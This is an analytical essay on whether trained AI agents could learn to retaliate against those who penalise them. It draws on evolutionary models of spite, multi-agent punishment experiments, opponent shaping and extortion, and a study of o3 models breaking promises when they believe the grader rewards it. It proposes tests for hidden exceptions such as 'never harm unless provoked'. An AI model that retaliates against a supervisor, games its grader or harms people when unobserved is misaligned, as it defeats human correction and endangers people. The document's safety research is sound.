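Thieves in these games discover a victim's taste by suffering punishment. In another family of models, players know one another's preferences from the start, and evolution selects the preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe a simple example. Each of two players chooses a number a, and player 1 receives

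u₁ = a₁ × (κa₂ + m − a₁)

If κ is negative, each player's activity harms the other, as when two robots draw on the same charging station. Each player maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's. Here α is a preference rather than a learning rate, and a negative α means spite. In this model the only evolutionarily stable preference is α = κ/(2 − κ), which is spiteful whenever κ is negative.

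With κ = −1 and m = 3, the stable α is −1/3. Two selfish robots each choose a = 1 and earn 1 point. If one becomes spiteful and the other knows it, the spiteful robot draws 1.2 and earns 1.08, while the selfish one cuts back to 0.9 and earns 0.81. The spiteful robot gains because the selfish one draws less. If the selfish robot doesn't know and still draws 1, the spiteful robot's preferred choice earns it only about 0.97, less than the 1 point it would earn without spite. Two spiteful robots earn about 0.84 each, less than two selfish ones.

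Like the zero-sum objective, this spite differs from vengefulness, but it shows that a preference works as a commitment only if other agents know about it and respond by backing down.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also explain that the standard result is fragile because it assumes players always choose the best response given their preferences. If a player can instead commit to a fixed action, spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable solution, since the fixed action can serve just as well. If the model also penalizes complicated strategies, it favors a simple fixed action in any single game. Across many different games, however, learning a separate action for each one adds complexity, and a general preference can be stable again. By that argument, a general preference is more useful to an agent that faces many kinds of conflict than to one that always plays the same game.

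### Hitting back at a punisher

Economists use the term counter-punishment for retaliation against a punisher. It is a response to punishment, whereas a victim who punishes a thief is responding to the original wrong. If the warehouse robot attacked the supervisor for stopping it, that would be closer to counter-punishment.

Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, models it in groups of three. In each round, a member can give up 1 point to provide 2 points to each of the others. Members can then punish one another, and anyone who suffers a punishment can hit back. In one version, each blow costs 0.5 points and takes 1.5 from its target. After each round, the group continues with a fixed probability. Four types compete, and the types that earn more become more common:

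- Punishers contribute and punish anyone who doesn't. If someone retaliates, they stop punishing and behave like conditional cooperators.
- Conditional cooperators contribute as long as at least one other member did so in the round before, and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators contribute only after someone has punished them.
- Retaliators never contribute, and hit back at anyone who punishes them.

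Suppose a retaliator joins two punishers. In the first round it loses 3 points to their punishments and spends 1 hitting both of them back. They then stop punishing but keep contributing, because each sees the other contribute. The retaliator has paid 4 points once to save the 1-point contribution in every round. This pays if the group lasts more than four rounds on average, which corresponds to a continuation probability above

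1 − 1/4 = 0.75

With a continuation probability of 0.6, the average group lasts 2.5 rounds and a population of punishers can keep retaliators out, but at 0.8 it lasts five rounds and retaliators can invade. Weaker punishments let retaliators invade when groups are shorter-lived. If an agent gives up about 0.29 points to take 0.86 from another, retaliation becomes worthwhile after about 2.3 rounds, so retaliators can invade even at 0.6, and the population ends up with no cooperation.

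At 0.8, with the stronger punishments, the population can settle into a mixture without punishers. Half of its members are conditional cooperators, and the rest are retaliators and reluctant cooperators. Members contribute 50 percent of the time in the first round and 37.5 percent in later ones. The population may need punishers to reach this mixture, because conditional cooperators can spread among defectors only once they make up more than a sixth of the population. In one of Wolff's simulations, cooperation never develops unless some punishers are present at the start. These punishers help the conditional cooperators pass that threshold and then die out.

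Random mutation changes the outcome because it keeps reintroducing every type. With 1 percent mutation and a continuation probability of 0.8, contributions rise to 60.4 percent in the first round and 52.9 percent in later ones. At a continuation probability of 0.6, weak mutation produces a cycle. Punishers establish cooperation, conditional cooperators replace them because they don't give up any payoff to punish, and retaliators then take over because few punishers remain. When nobody cooperates, retaliators do worse than reluctant cooperators when they occasionally meet a punisher, so retaliators decline and punishers return. The periods without cooperation tend to last longer than those with it.

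Much of this depends on punishers giving in after a single act of retaliation. Against two punishers who never gave in, the retaliator would lose 4 points in every round to save 1. Wolff leaves out such punishers because those who back down generally do at least as well, so the punisher faces the commitment problem too. Retaliation also depends on conditional cooperators tolerating one defector. If they insisted that everyone contribute, they would stop contributing after the first round and leave the retaliator nothing to take.

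The retaliators in Wolff's model follow a fixed rule that spreads when it deters punishers, and they don't enjoy hurting them. The model therefore explains how deterrent retaliation can evolve, but it doesn't show that a taste for retaliation would evolve.

Janssen and Bushman (2008) had earlier studied how retaliation affects the evolution of punishment. According to the Computational Model Library's *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation*, which hosts their code, they found that neither cooperation nor costly punishment on behalf of the group evolves in larger populations when retaliation is possible. Wolff objects that they assume agents retaliate without explaining why, and argues that retaliation couldn't arise in the situations they study. Their model is therefore evidence about the damage retaliation can do, but it doesn't help predict when retaliation will appear.

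People sometimes punish those who punish them, and the threat of this changes how others behave. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, had groups play a game in which each member benefits when others contribute but saves money by contributing less. When free riders could punish in return, cooperators punished them less and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

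A 2004 draft of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that contributions fell about as fast as they did without any punishment, whether players kept the same partners or played with strangers. The result with strangers suggests that expecting retaliation in the same round is enough to deter punishers, even when they have no history with the other player.

Players who retaliate often have no legitimate complaint. In another experiment, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, both strong and weak players who had cooperated less than their partner were more likely to punish that partner if the partner had punished them in the previous round. An agent that copies people might therefore retaliate even when the punishment was fair.

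### Applying the models to a trained agent

Training one robot on a fixed reward function reproduces very little of the thief-and-victim simulations. The table shows the closest counterpart to each part of them.

| In the simulations | In training an AI system | When one robot faces a trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, which decides which agents reproduce | The results by which developers decide which system to keep or copy | May select between finished robots, but not between inherited tastes |
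| A reward function that evolves | A reward function that developers or a search program revise between training runs | Fixed by the engineers |
| An opponent that learns to back down | A supervisor or another agent that changes its behaviour after retaliation | The trainer is often out of reach, and can retrain the robot |

If engineers keep the reward function fixed, the robot has no inherited bonus for revenge that could grow from one generation to the next, so the evolutionary results give no reason to expect one. These models don't address whether ordinary training can instill a similar value in the network itself.

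A thief facing a resolute victim can only steal or stop stealing, but a trainer who sees the robot hit back can also change its parameters until it no longer does. Retaliation therefore makes the trainer more likely to intervene. An openly vengeful preference is useful as a commitment only while the other side can't edit it. A supervisor in deployment may be unable to change the robot's parameters, and if she becomes more cautious after an attack, she is more like the learning thief.

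Developers can recreate the conditions for evolution by searching over reward functions. Suppose a developer tries twenty of them, trains a warehouse robot with each among other learning robots, and keeps the robot that delivers the most boxes. One reward function gives the robot a bonus for blocking robots that have blocked it. The robot loses two deliveries a day to blocking, but the others learn to give way, which lets it make six more. The developer therefore keeps a robot that retaliates, without having intended to create one. If the other robots had run fixed programs, they would not have learned to give way. The bonus would only have reduced deliveries by two a day, and the developer would have discarded it.

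Something similar can happen when several developers choose how their agents learn. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes the base game that the agents play from a learning game in which developers choose the agents' learning algorithms. The agents' cumulative rewards determine the payoffs in the learning game, so a developer may gain by submitting an algorithm that is hard to intimidate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) finds that when learning rules evolve according to long-run payoffs, purely selfish learning is unstable in most of the classical two-player games. Preferences about other players could therefore evolve, but they need not be vengeful.

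A harm penalty makes a taste for revenge harder to sustain if the search can't alter the penalty. A robot learning from immediate rewards will keep retaliating for its own sake only if its bonus for retaliating exceeds the points it loses by attacking (c) plus the expected penalty (dH). With c = 2, H = 100 and certain detection, the bonus must exceed 102 points. But if the search can adjust every part of the reward function and selects robots only by the boxes they deliver, it can shrink the penalty as easily as it can add a bonus. A developer who runs such a search should prevent it from changing the harm penalty and count injuries when choosing which robot to keep. Testing the winning robot against opponents that never back down would also help, since a robot with a taste for revenge would keep giving up points to punish them.

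## Simulating agents that can punish one another

Over many generations, agents in the thief-and-victim simulations evolved a preference for retaliation. Agents that learn within a single lifetime might also learn to retaliate, if they can hurt one another and retaliating increases their reward. Several research groups have let learning agents punish each other, mostly to test whether punishment leads to cooperation.

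### What a test needs

Suppose two robots share a charging dock. In each round, a robot can wait its turn or push in. Each robot loses 2 points a round to delays, but a robot that waits loses 1 more point and saves the other robot 2. So if both wait, each loses 1 point, and if both push in, each loses 2. If only one waits, it loses 3 points and the other loses nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each robot does better by pushing in, whatever the other does, but both do better if both wait than if both push in. Waiting is called cooperating, and pushing in is called defecting.

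Testing for retaliation also requires giving each robot an action that lowers both the other's reward and its own, such as parking across the other's aisle. If blocking the aisle didn't lower its own reward, a robot might do it even when the other hadn't harmed it.

The robots must also be able to observe and remember who did what, including who blocked whom. A robot that sees only whether the other waited or pushed in can learn to punish pushing in, but it can't learn to retaliate against a robot that blocked it, because its observations don't include the block.

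The experimenter also needs a comparison in which retaliation can't affect the future, such as a final round that both robots can predict and have already encountered in training.

### Why independent learners rarely learn to deter

In a common form of training, independent learners play a batch of episodes with fixed policies and update them only afterwards. If one robot blocks another for pushing in, it loses reward in that episode, but the other robot won't change its policy until the batch is over. A higher discount factor doesn't help, since the benefit of blocking appears only in a later batch, and the learning rule can't credit it to the earlier block.

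An independent learner can still discover deterrence if the other side already backs down within an episode. For example, if a supervisor becomes cautious as soon as the robot attacks her, the attack and its benefit to the robot occur in the same episode, so ordinary learning can connect them.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, trained populations of five independent learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran each experiment 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run. After every round, agents could punish their partner, an agent from another pair, or either, depending on the experiment. An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 of those 10 points back.

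No population in this version learned to punish, and all ended up defecting. This happened even when agents chose their partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. Any later benefits of punishing weren't enough for the agents to learn to accept an immediate loss.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. The agents didn't choose whether to punish; every cooperator punished its defecting neighbours with a fixed probability of 0.2. Without punishment, about 47 percent of agents cooperated. When the punisher lost 0.4 points per punishment, cooperation died out in the runs with a penalty of 0.60 to 0.62 and took over in those with a penalty of 0.63 to 0.65. Only cooperators lost points by punishing, so an agent could avoid that loss by defecting. Weak punishment with a large loss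 to the punisher therefore left less cooperation than no punishment. Defectors couldn't punish anyone, so they couldn't retaliate against the punishers.

### Paying agents to punish

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's other version, an agent lost 10 points whenever it punished another, but got 12 back if the other agent was a defector, for a net gain of 2. It got nothing back for punishing a cooperator, which they call unjust punishment. All the populations now learned to punish and to cooperate.

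When agents could punish only their partners, unjust punishment was widespread early in training. No motive is needed to explain this, because the agents initially chose at random about 89 percent of the time. From around episode 140, they rapidly learned to punish defectors and spare cooperators. Cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350, and punishment then became rare because few defectors remained.

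Populations that also punished agents from other pairs cooperated more, but never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Populations that punished only their partners collected the most reward because they wasted less of it on punishment.

The agents learned to punish because it immediately earned them 2 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that learning agents discover deterrence. It also can't show retaliation against punishers, because an agent deciding whether to punish saw only the last moves in the prisoner's dilemma, not earlier punishments. When agents also saw the target's reputation, which reflected its past punishing as well as its past moves, the populations drifted towards defection. The memory that makes retaliation possible can therefore also make punishment harder to learn.

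In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each agent chose its own move and, at the same time, a move for which to penalise its partner. If the partner made that move, the penalty went from the partner's reward to the punisher's. Two independent Q-learners reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma after about 500 steps. With 32, 64 or 128 agents, paired at random at each step, cooperation rose above 90 percent.

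In the 64-agent game, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection. The other 14 or so took points from agents for cooperating. About ten of these cooperated themselves, and about four defected.

It is surprising that more agents didn't learn to penalise cooperation. In the two-player version, the penalty that worked best was 2 points. If both agents cooperate and penalise defection, neither is penalised and each earns 1 point. If one of them switches to penalising cooperation, it earns 3 and its partner gets −1. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the game, and they suggest that cooperation may have lasted because the agents gradually stopped experimenting. An agent that kept learning might have discovered that penalising cooperation earns more.

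These agents couldn't retaliate against punishers either. In the large groups, they saw only the share of agents that had cooperated in the previous step, and they met a new partner each time.

### Punishing by a formula

Another approach takes the decision to punish away from the learning algorithm. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has each agent train a network to predict which of another agent's moves would harm it most. When the other agent makes one of those moves, a formula sets the penalty according to how harmful the move is. The punisher also loses reward in proportion to the penalty.

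The formula also tracks whether punishment works. If another agent's defections failed to fall in eight of the past ten periods, the agent punishes the next one with a probability of only 0.2. This saves points when the other agent can't learn, but it also lets an agent avoid most fines by defecting for long enough, much as a thief with fixed behavior can get a victim that learns to stop retaliating.

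Tang and colleagues work out how large the fine must be when five agents can each pay 1 point into a pool, which is tripled and split equally. An agent gets back 0.6 points of its own contribution, so it saves 0.4 by not contributing. Contributing is therefore better if each of the other four agents would fine it more than 0.1 for not doing so. In simulations, agents cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more, even when a full punishment cost the punisher 1.4 points. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

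In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The method earned 24.6 points in total. It earned 0.01 when an untrained network replaced the one that detects harmful moves, but it still earned 24.6 when the probability of punishing was fixed at 1. Among agents that all respond to fines, detecting harmful moves seems to matter much more than deciding when to stop punishing.

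Rewarding agents for punishing others worked less well in these more complex games. In three of the four environments, agents trained with Schmid and colleagues' method neglected the game to pursue rewards from penalties, and did worse than ordinary independent learners.

Tang and colleagues' agents punish one another for defecting, but never for punishing. The researchers train the network on the reward from the game before subtracting any fines, so nothing in its training teaches it to classify a fine as a harmful move.

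### Learning how the other agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with an algorithm called LOLA.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that define their policies. An independent learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁ while θ₂ stays where it is. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own, and adds the effect of that step:

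change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

Here δ is the agent's own step size and η is the learning rate it assumes for the other agent. The last two factors measure how much agent 1 would gain if θ₂ rose, and how much a change in θ₁ would push agent 2 towards raising θ₂.

The charging dock has the same payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, and a simplified version is enough to work through one step. Robot A waits with probability x if robot B waited in the last round, and with probability y if B pushed in. Robot B waits with probability q in every round. The probabilities x, y and q all start at 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.96, as in the original experiments. Returns are discounted averages per round.

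Waiting more often costs A points directly. Raising x or y lowers A's return at a rate of 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48, so an independent learner lowers both. To calculate the extra term, A needs B's incentive to wait, which is

∂V₂/∂q = 1.92 × (x − y) − 1

At the start x equals y, so B's incentive is −1 and B is learning to push in. Raising x would increase the incentive, and raising y would reduce it. Robot A gains 2 points for each unit increase in q. With η = 0.5, the extra term is 0.5 × 2 × 1.92 = 1.92 for x and −1.92 for y. The table shows the result with δ = 0.05.

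| | x, after B waited | y, after B pushed in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on A's return | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Effect through B's learning | +1.92 | −1.92 |
| New value for an independent learner | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| New value for LOLA | 0.572 | 0.380 |

Robot A has started to wait after robot B waits and to push in after B pushes in. Once x exceeds y by about 0.52, B does better by learning to wait. Reaching that gap takes three such steps if q stays at 0.5.

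The full version of this behaviour is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. In 50 training runs, the policies of two LOLA agents matched tit-for-tat 81.0 percent of the time, and the agents earned an average of −1.06 points a round. Two independent learners matched it 20.8 percent of the time and earned −1.98. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner earned −1.54, which was still better than the average for two independent learners.

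In this game, pushing in is both the offence and the punishment, so tit-for-tat also retaliates against punishers. If A pushes in once by mistake, B pushes in to punish it. Then A pushes in because B did, and the two keep taking turns pushing in, losing an average of 1.5 points a round instead of 1. But neither robot loses extra points by punishing, because pushing in always saves a point.

The same rule can also teach an agent to punish even when punishing loses it points. In the earlier example, a thief takes 2 points and the victim can give up 1 point to take 3 from the thief. If the thief steals half the time and the victim punishes half of the thefts, punishing more often lowers the victim's immediate return at a rate of 0.5, so an independent learner learns to stop punishing. A LOLA victim also accounts for how punishment changes the thief's learning, which raises the victim's return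 at a rate of 2.5 × 3 × η, or 3.75 with η = 0.5, so it learns to punish more.

The 3.75 depends on the learning rate that the victim assumes for the thief, and the real thief may not be learning at all. A LOLA victim would then keep punishing a thief that never stops stealing, and lose a point each time. It would do so because it wrongly assumes that the thief is learning, but an auditor could easily mistake this for vengefulness.

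LOLA agents make a similar mistake. *COLA* (2022) describes them as arrogant because each assumes that its opponent is an independent learner and doesn't account for the opponent's attempts to shape it. When Tang and colleagues gave LOLA agents a punishing action in the Coin Game, the agents still took some of each other's coins.

Newer methods drop some of LOLA's assumptions. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the agent can shape the other's beliefs instead of predicting changes in the other's parameters, if it knows how its actions affect those beliefs. This is arguably more realistic for the warehouse, because a supervisor, instead of following a gradient, forms an opinion of whether the robot retaliates.

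*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that works with more than two agents. The advantage of an action is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average in that situation. With two agents, the method replaces an agent's own advantage with

own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × other agent's advantage

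where β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.96, and an attack has an advantage of −1 for the attacker and −3 for the other agent. If the attacker's past advantages add up to −2, the attack scores −1 + 0.96 × 6 = 4.76, so training makes it more likely. If they add up to +2, it scores −6.76. The formula therefore favours costly attacks after things have gone badly, without any built-in wish for revenge.

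However, the sum includes every disappointing outcome, regardless of who was responsible. With several agents, the same sum multiplies each agent's advantage, so a robot blocked by one agent could learn to retaliate against all of them.

### Extorting an agent that learns from penalties

An agent that changes its behaviour to avoid penalties can be controlled by anyone able to impose them. Paul Christiano's essay *Implicit extortion* (2018) describes an extortioner who never makes a threat but hurts the target whenever it doesn't do what the extortioner wants. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to comply. A policy of ignoring threats doesn't help the agent, because it never receives one.

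Suppose robot B is trying to get robot A's slot at the charging dock, and the slot is worth 1 point to either of them. Whenever A keeps the slot, B blocks A's aisle, so A loses 3 points and B loses 0.5. Robot A learns to give up the slot, since losing 1 point is better than losing 3. If this takes 20 blocks, B loses 10 points and recovers them in the next ten rounds.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show how badly a learner can do against an opponent that shapes its learning. They trained pairs of small language models to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One model updated after every 20-round episode, as an independent learner would. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its total reward reflected how the first model had changed over those episodes. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

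Two independent learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady while its opponent went on cooperating, and then cut back further. Giving an independent learner a summary of the episode so far did not produce this effect.

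Shaping can also help both players. In a stag hunt, where two players do best if they both choose the riskier option, two independent learners earned 1.30 each, while a shaper and a learner playing together earned 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model on games with two moves, and the shaper had no separate way to punish.

### Would readiness to retaliate protect the learner?

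Game theorists have a precise model of extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that, whatever the other player does,

extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (other player's payoff − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the other player's. The other player still earns most by cooperating fully, so a player that learns will give in.

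*Outlearning extortioners* looks for unbending strategies, fixed ways of playing that make greater extortion less profitable. Generous strategies are one kind. The table applies the paper's formulas to a game that pays each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the example, the unbending player keeps its own average payoff twice as far below 3 points as the extortioner's. For instance, it can always cooperate after mutual cooperation, but cooperate with a probability of only 0.3 after the other player exploits it. Each cell gives the extortioner's average payoff, then the other player's.

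| Extortion factor | Against a player that has given in | Against an unbending player |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a fair split | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |

Refusing to give in to an extortioner benefits a player only if the extortioner learns. Against a player that never gives in, an extortioner maximises its own payoff by offering a fair split. But if the extortioner never changes, the player that refuses gets 1.40 instead of the 1.91 it could have had by giving in.

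The unbending player protects itself by withholding cooperation, without having to attack. Refusal would also be enough at the charging dock. If A keeps its slot however often B blocks the aisle, B loses 0.5 points each time and gains nothing, so B will eventually stop if it can learn. Retaliation could speed this up by making B lose more points per block, but A would lose points too and might provoke further blocks.

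If B loses nothing by blocking, refusal gives it no reason to stop. A human supervisor who only has to type in a penalty is in a similar position. Retaliation could then deter extortion where refusal can't, but it would also deter legitimate penalties. The robot's rewards are the same whether a supervisor penalises it for injuring people or a thief penalises it for guarding the stock. If it retaliated against both, it would be harder to rob, but its supervisor would also find it harder to correct.

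A developer has safer ways to protect the robot from extortion, which don't give it any reason to hurt someone. The developer can leave losses that strangers impose out of the data used to update the robot's policy, so that a stranger can still delay the robot but can't train it. The developer can also freeze the policy in deployment, or have a person review each update.

### The missing experiment

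None of these experiments trains an agent with a harm penalty and then lets it retaliate against whoever imposed the penalty. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run in a simulated warehouse.

The punisher should be a second agent with its own rewards, which watches the robot and decides whether to deduct points when the robot injures a simulated worker. The robot needs a memory and must be able to see who imposed each penalty. It also needs a way to hurt the punisher by giving up some of its own points, such as giving up 2 points to cause a delay that loses the punisher 10. The harm penalty should apply to both injuries and this delay in some runs, and only to injuries in others. Comparing the two sets of runs would show whether a penalty for harm also suppresses retaliation.

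Three groups of robots would help to separate the possible causes:

| Group | Source of the losses in training |
|---|---|
| Punished | The second agent penalises injuries |
| Automatic penalty | A fixed function penalises injuries, and the second agent only watches |
| Faults | Power faults cost the robot as much as the first group's penalties, at times unrelated to injuries |

After training, each robot would meet the agent that penalised it, an equally powerful agent that never penalised it, and a former punisher that has lost its power. Some of these meetings should take place in a final round, and training should include final rounds too. If the punished robots delay all three agents equally, they aren't retaliating. Otherwise, as with the crate in the supervisor's path, whom they delay and when would help to distinguish between deterrence, vengefulness and attempts to disable the punisher.

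The experiment should test independent learners and agents that shape their opponents against punishers that back down at different speeds. Independent learners should retaliate mainly against punishers that back down within an episode. Opponent shapers should also retaliate against punishers that back down only between episodes. If independent learners retaliate against a punisher that never backs down, their rewards can't explain the retaliation, and the experimenter should look for a habit or value instilled by training.

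Each group needs many separate training runs, because even thousands of encounters with one trained robot reveal very little about how often the same training would produce another like it.

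## Checking whether training has produced vengefulness

The values that training instills can be hard to detect, because networks that behave identically throughout training can still value different things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right led to the coin, the agent's score did not reveal the mistake.

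### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. When the robot earns points for a delivery, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising the loading bay and steering towards it. It strengthens thoughts about points only if the robot already had them and they helped produce the action. If every loading bay had a blue wall, the robot might come to value blue walls just as it might come to value points, and Turner sees no special reason to expect either.

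Turner argues that when developers keep the agents that score highly, they need not end up with agents that want a high score, because selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim for it. Similarly, a robot that avoids every harm penalty might value avoiding penalties, keeping people safe, keeping its distance from people, or sparing anyone who has left it alone.

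Proofs that an algorithm finds the best policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. No developer would let a real robot try every way of injuring people, and even a simulation can't cover every situation, so these proofs don't establish whether training has made an agent vengeful.

Turner's argument works best for algorithms that adjust a policy after each reward. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward comes much closer to pursuing reward. Critics object that the argument treats such planners as exceptions, although they include AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go.

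Language models raise another difficulty. Their pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, so they can reason about graders from the start of reward training, and that training can strengthen the reasoning. Turner conceded in 2025 that he hadn't understood this when he first made the argument. Reasoning about the grader is also useful in every task, whereas a goal such as tidying shelves is useful in only one.

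### Models that follow their grader

Højmark and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provide the best evidence that this happens. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. To vary those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, which a capable model may recognise as a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

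| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during training, and it also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

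A reward-seeking robot isn't vengeful. As long as it believed that the grader penalises injuring its supervisor, it would spare her even if she had punished it. But a harm penalty may protect her less than it seems to. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misconduct may change only what a reward-seeker believes the grader rewards in particular settings.

A developer could check for vengefulness by training two copies of a model on different documents. One copy would learn that the grader penalises retaliation, and the other that the grader rewards it. A model that seeks reward would retaliate mainly in the second case. If both copies retaliate equally often, and only against people who had punished them, the developer should look for a habit or value that doesn't depend on the grader.

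### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues define spite as valuing the frustration of other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions, which makes vengefulness one form of it. They describe four ways training could produce spite, and a harm penalty doesn't fully block any of them.

Spite can arise as a commitment device, as in the simulations where a taste for punishing thieves evolved. When others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they give in. A harm penalty discourages this only when the agent carries out its threat against a human. If the threat works, nobody gets hurt and the agent isn't penalized. The penalty also doesn't apply when the agent threatens other robots.

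Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, when harming others raises the agent's score whether or not they change their behaviour. Suppose a developer trains ten robots together and keeps the one that delivers the most boxes. A robot can win by delivering more or by making the other nine deliver less. The harm penalty doesn't apply when it sabotages another robot, and a robot that comes to value its rivals' failure might treat human rivals the same way. If the robots also compete against people in training, a large enough penalty stops detected injuries from raising a robot's score, but the robot can still gain by making people fail in other ways.

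Imitation can also produce vengefulness. If a network learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, valuing harm to wrongdoers may be the simplest way to reproduce their behavior. Imitation training scores the network on how closely it matches the demonstrations, with no harm penalty. The penalty can only act later, on retaliation that occurs during reinforcement learning.

Finally, spite can come from faulty generalisation, even when training contains little or no pressure towards it. Macé and colleagues see a possible parallel in people, whose vengefulness probably evolved as a deterrent but who sometimes take disproportionate revenge. They quote a review which found that people who set punishments pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it prevents future harm. A harm penalty can't reliably prevent faulty generalisation, because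 the error may appear only in situations that training left out. The penalty could conceivably even contribute, since a robot that can read its own logs sees a loss follow every injury it causes and might learn that whoever does harm should suffer for it.

### Threats that training never carries out

Macé and colleagues point out that training may fail to correct excessive punishments if the threat of them deters everyone, because the punishments then never happen during training. Their example is the grim trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other player defects and then punishes forever.

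Suppose a thief can steal 2 points. A mild victim gives up 1 point to take 3 from the thief, and a harsh victim gives up 100 points to take 300. Either punishment makes theft a loss, so a thief that has learned this leaves both victims alone. Both victims then earn 0 points, so selection can't favour the mild one. If thieves still steal by mistake once in 10,000 rounds, the mild victim gives up an average of 0.0001 points a round to punish them, and the harsh one gives up 0.01. Random variation in training could easily hide such a small difference.

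Adding a harm penalty doesn't help if the punishment never happens. Let e be the probability that an episode includes a provocation, and x the probability that the robot then retaliates. As before, retaliation takes c points' worth of time and brings a penalty H with probability d. The robot's average loss per episode is

e × x × (c + dH)

With c = 2, H = 100 and certain detection, lowering x by 0.1 saves the robot an average of 1.02 points per episode if one episode in ten includes a provocation, and about 0.01 points if one in a thousand does. If no episode includes a provocation, lowering x saves nothing, however large the penalty is.

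The algorithm also learns from the penalty only when the robot retaliates. If the robot retaliates after 1 percent of provocations, and one episode in a thousand includes a provocation, it receives the penalty about once in 100,000 episodes. Byrnes makes the related point that in most algorithms for agents that plan, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered doesn't influence what the agent currently wants.

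The reward does nothing to prevent harsh punishment, but that doesn't mean it will appear. Macé and colleagues suggest that one reason it might is that it may be simpler for a network to value punishment for its own sake than to work out which punishments are useful.

### The "unless provoked" gap

The same problem can leave an unintended exception in a robot's rule against harm. Suppose nobody ever stops the robot, blocks its way or strikes it during training. The rules "never harm" and "never harm unless provoked" then lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. The table lists two ordinary training cases, then four in which the rules might lead to different actions.

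| Situation in which the robot could injure someone | Never harm | Never harm unless provoked | Does the reward separate the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is in the way, and shoving him would save time | Waits | Waits | No |
| The supervisor walks past | Lets her pass | Lets her pass | No |
| Added: the supervisor has just stopped the robot | Leaves her alone | May injure her | Yes |
| Added: a worker has kicked the robot | Leaves him alone | May injure him | Yes |
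| Added: the supervisor stopped the robot yesterday, and nothing would detect an injury today | Leaves her alone | May injure her | No |
| Added: a power fault has stopped the robot, and the supervisor is nearby | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | No |

A tester who hides a camera can use the case without detection to reveal the exception, but not to train it away. The power fault is a control, as it was for the dropped crate.

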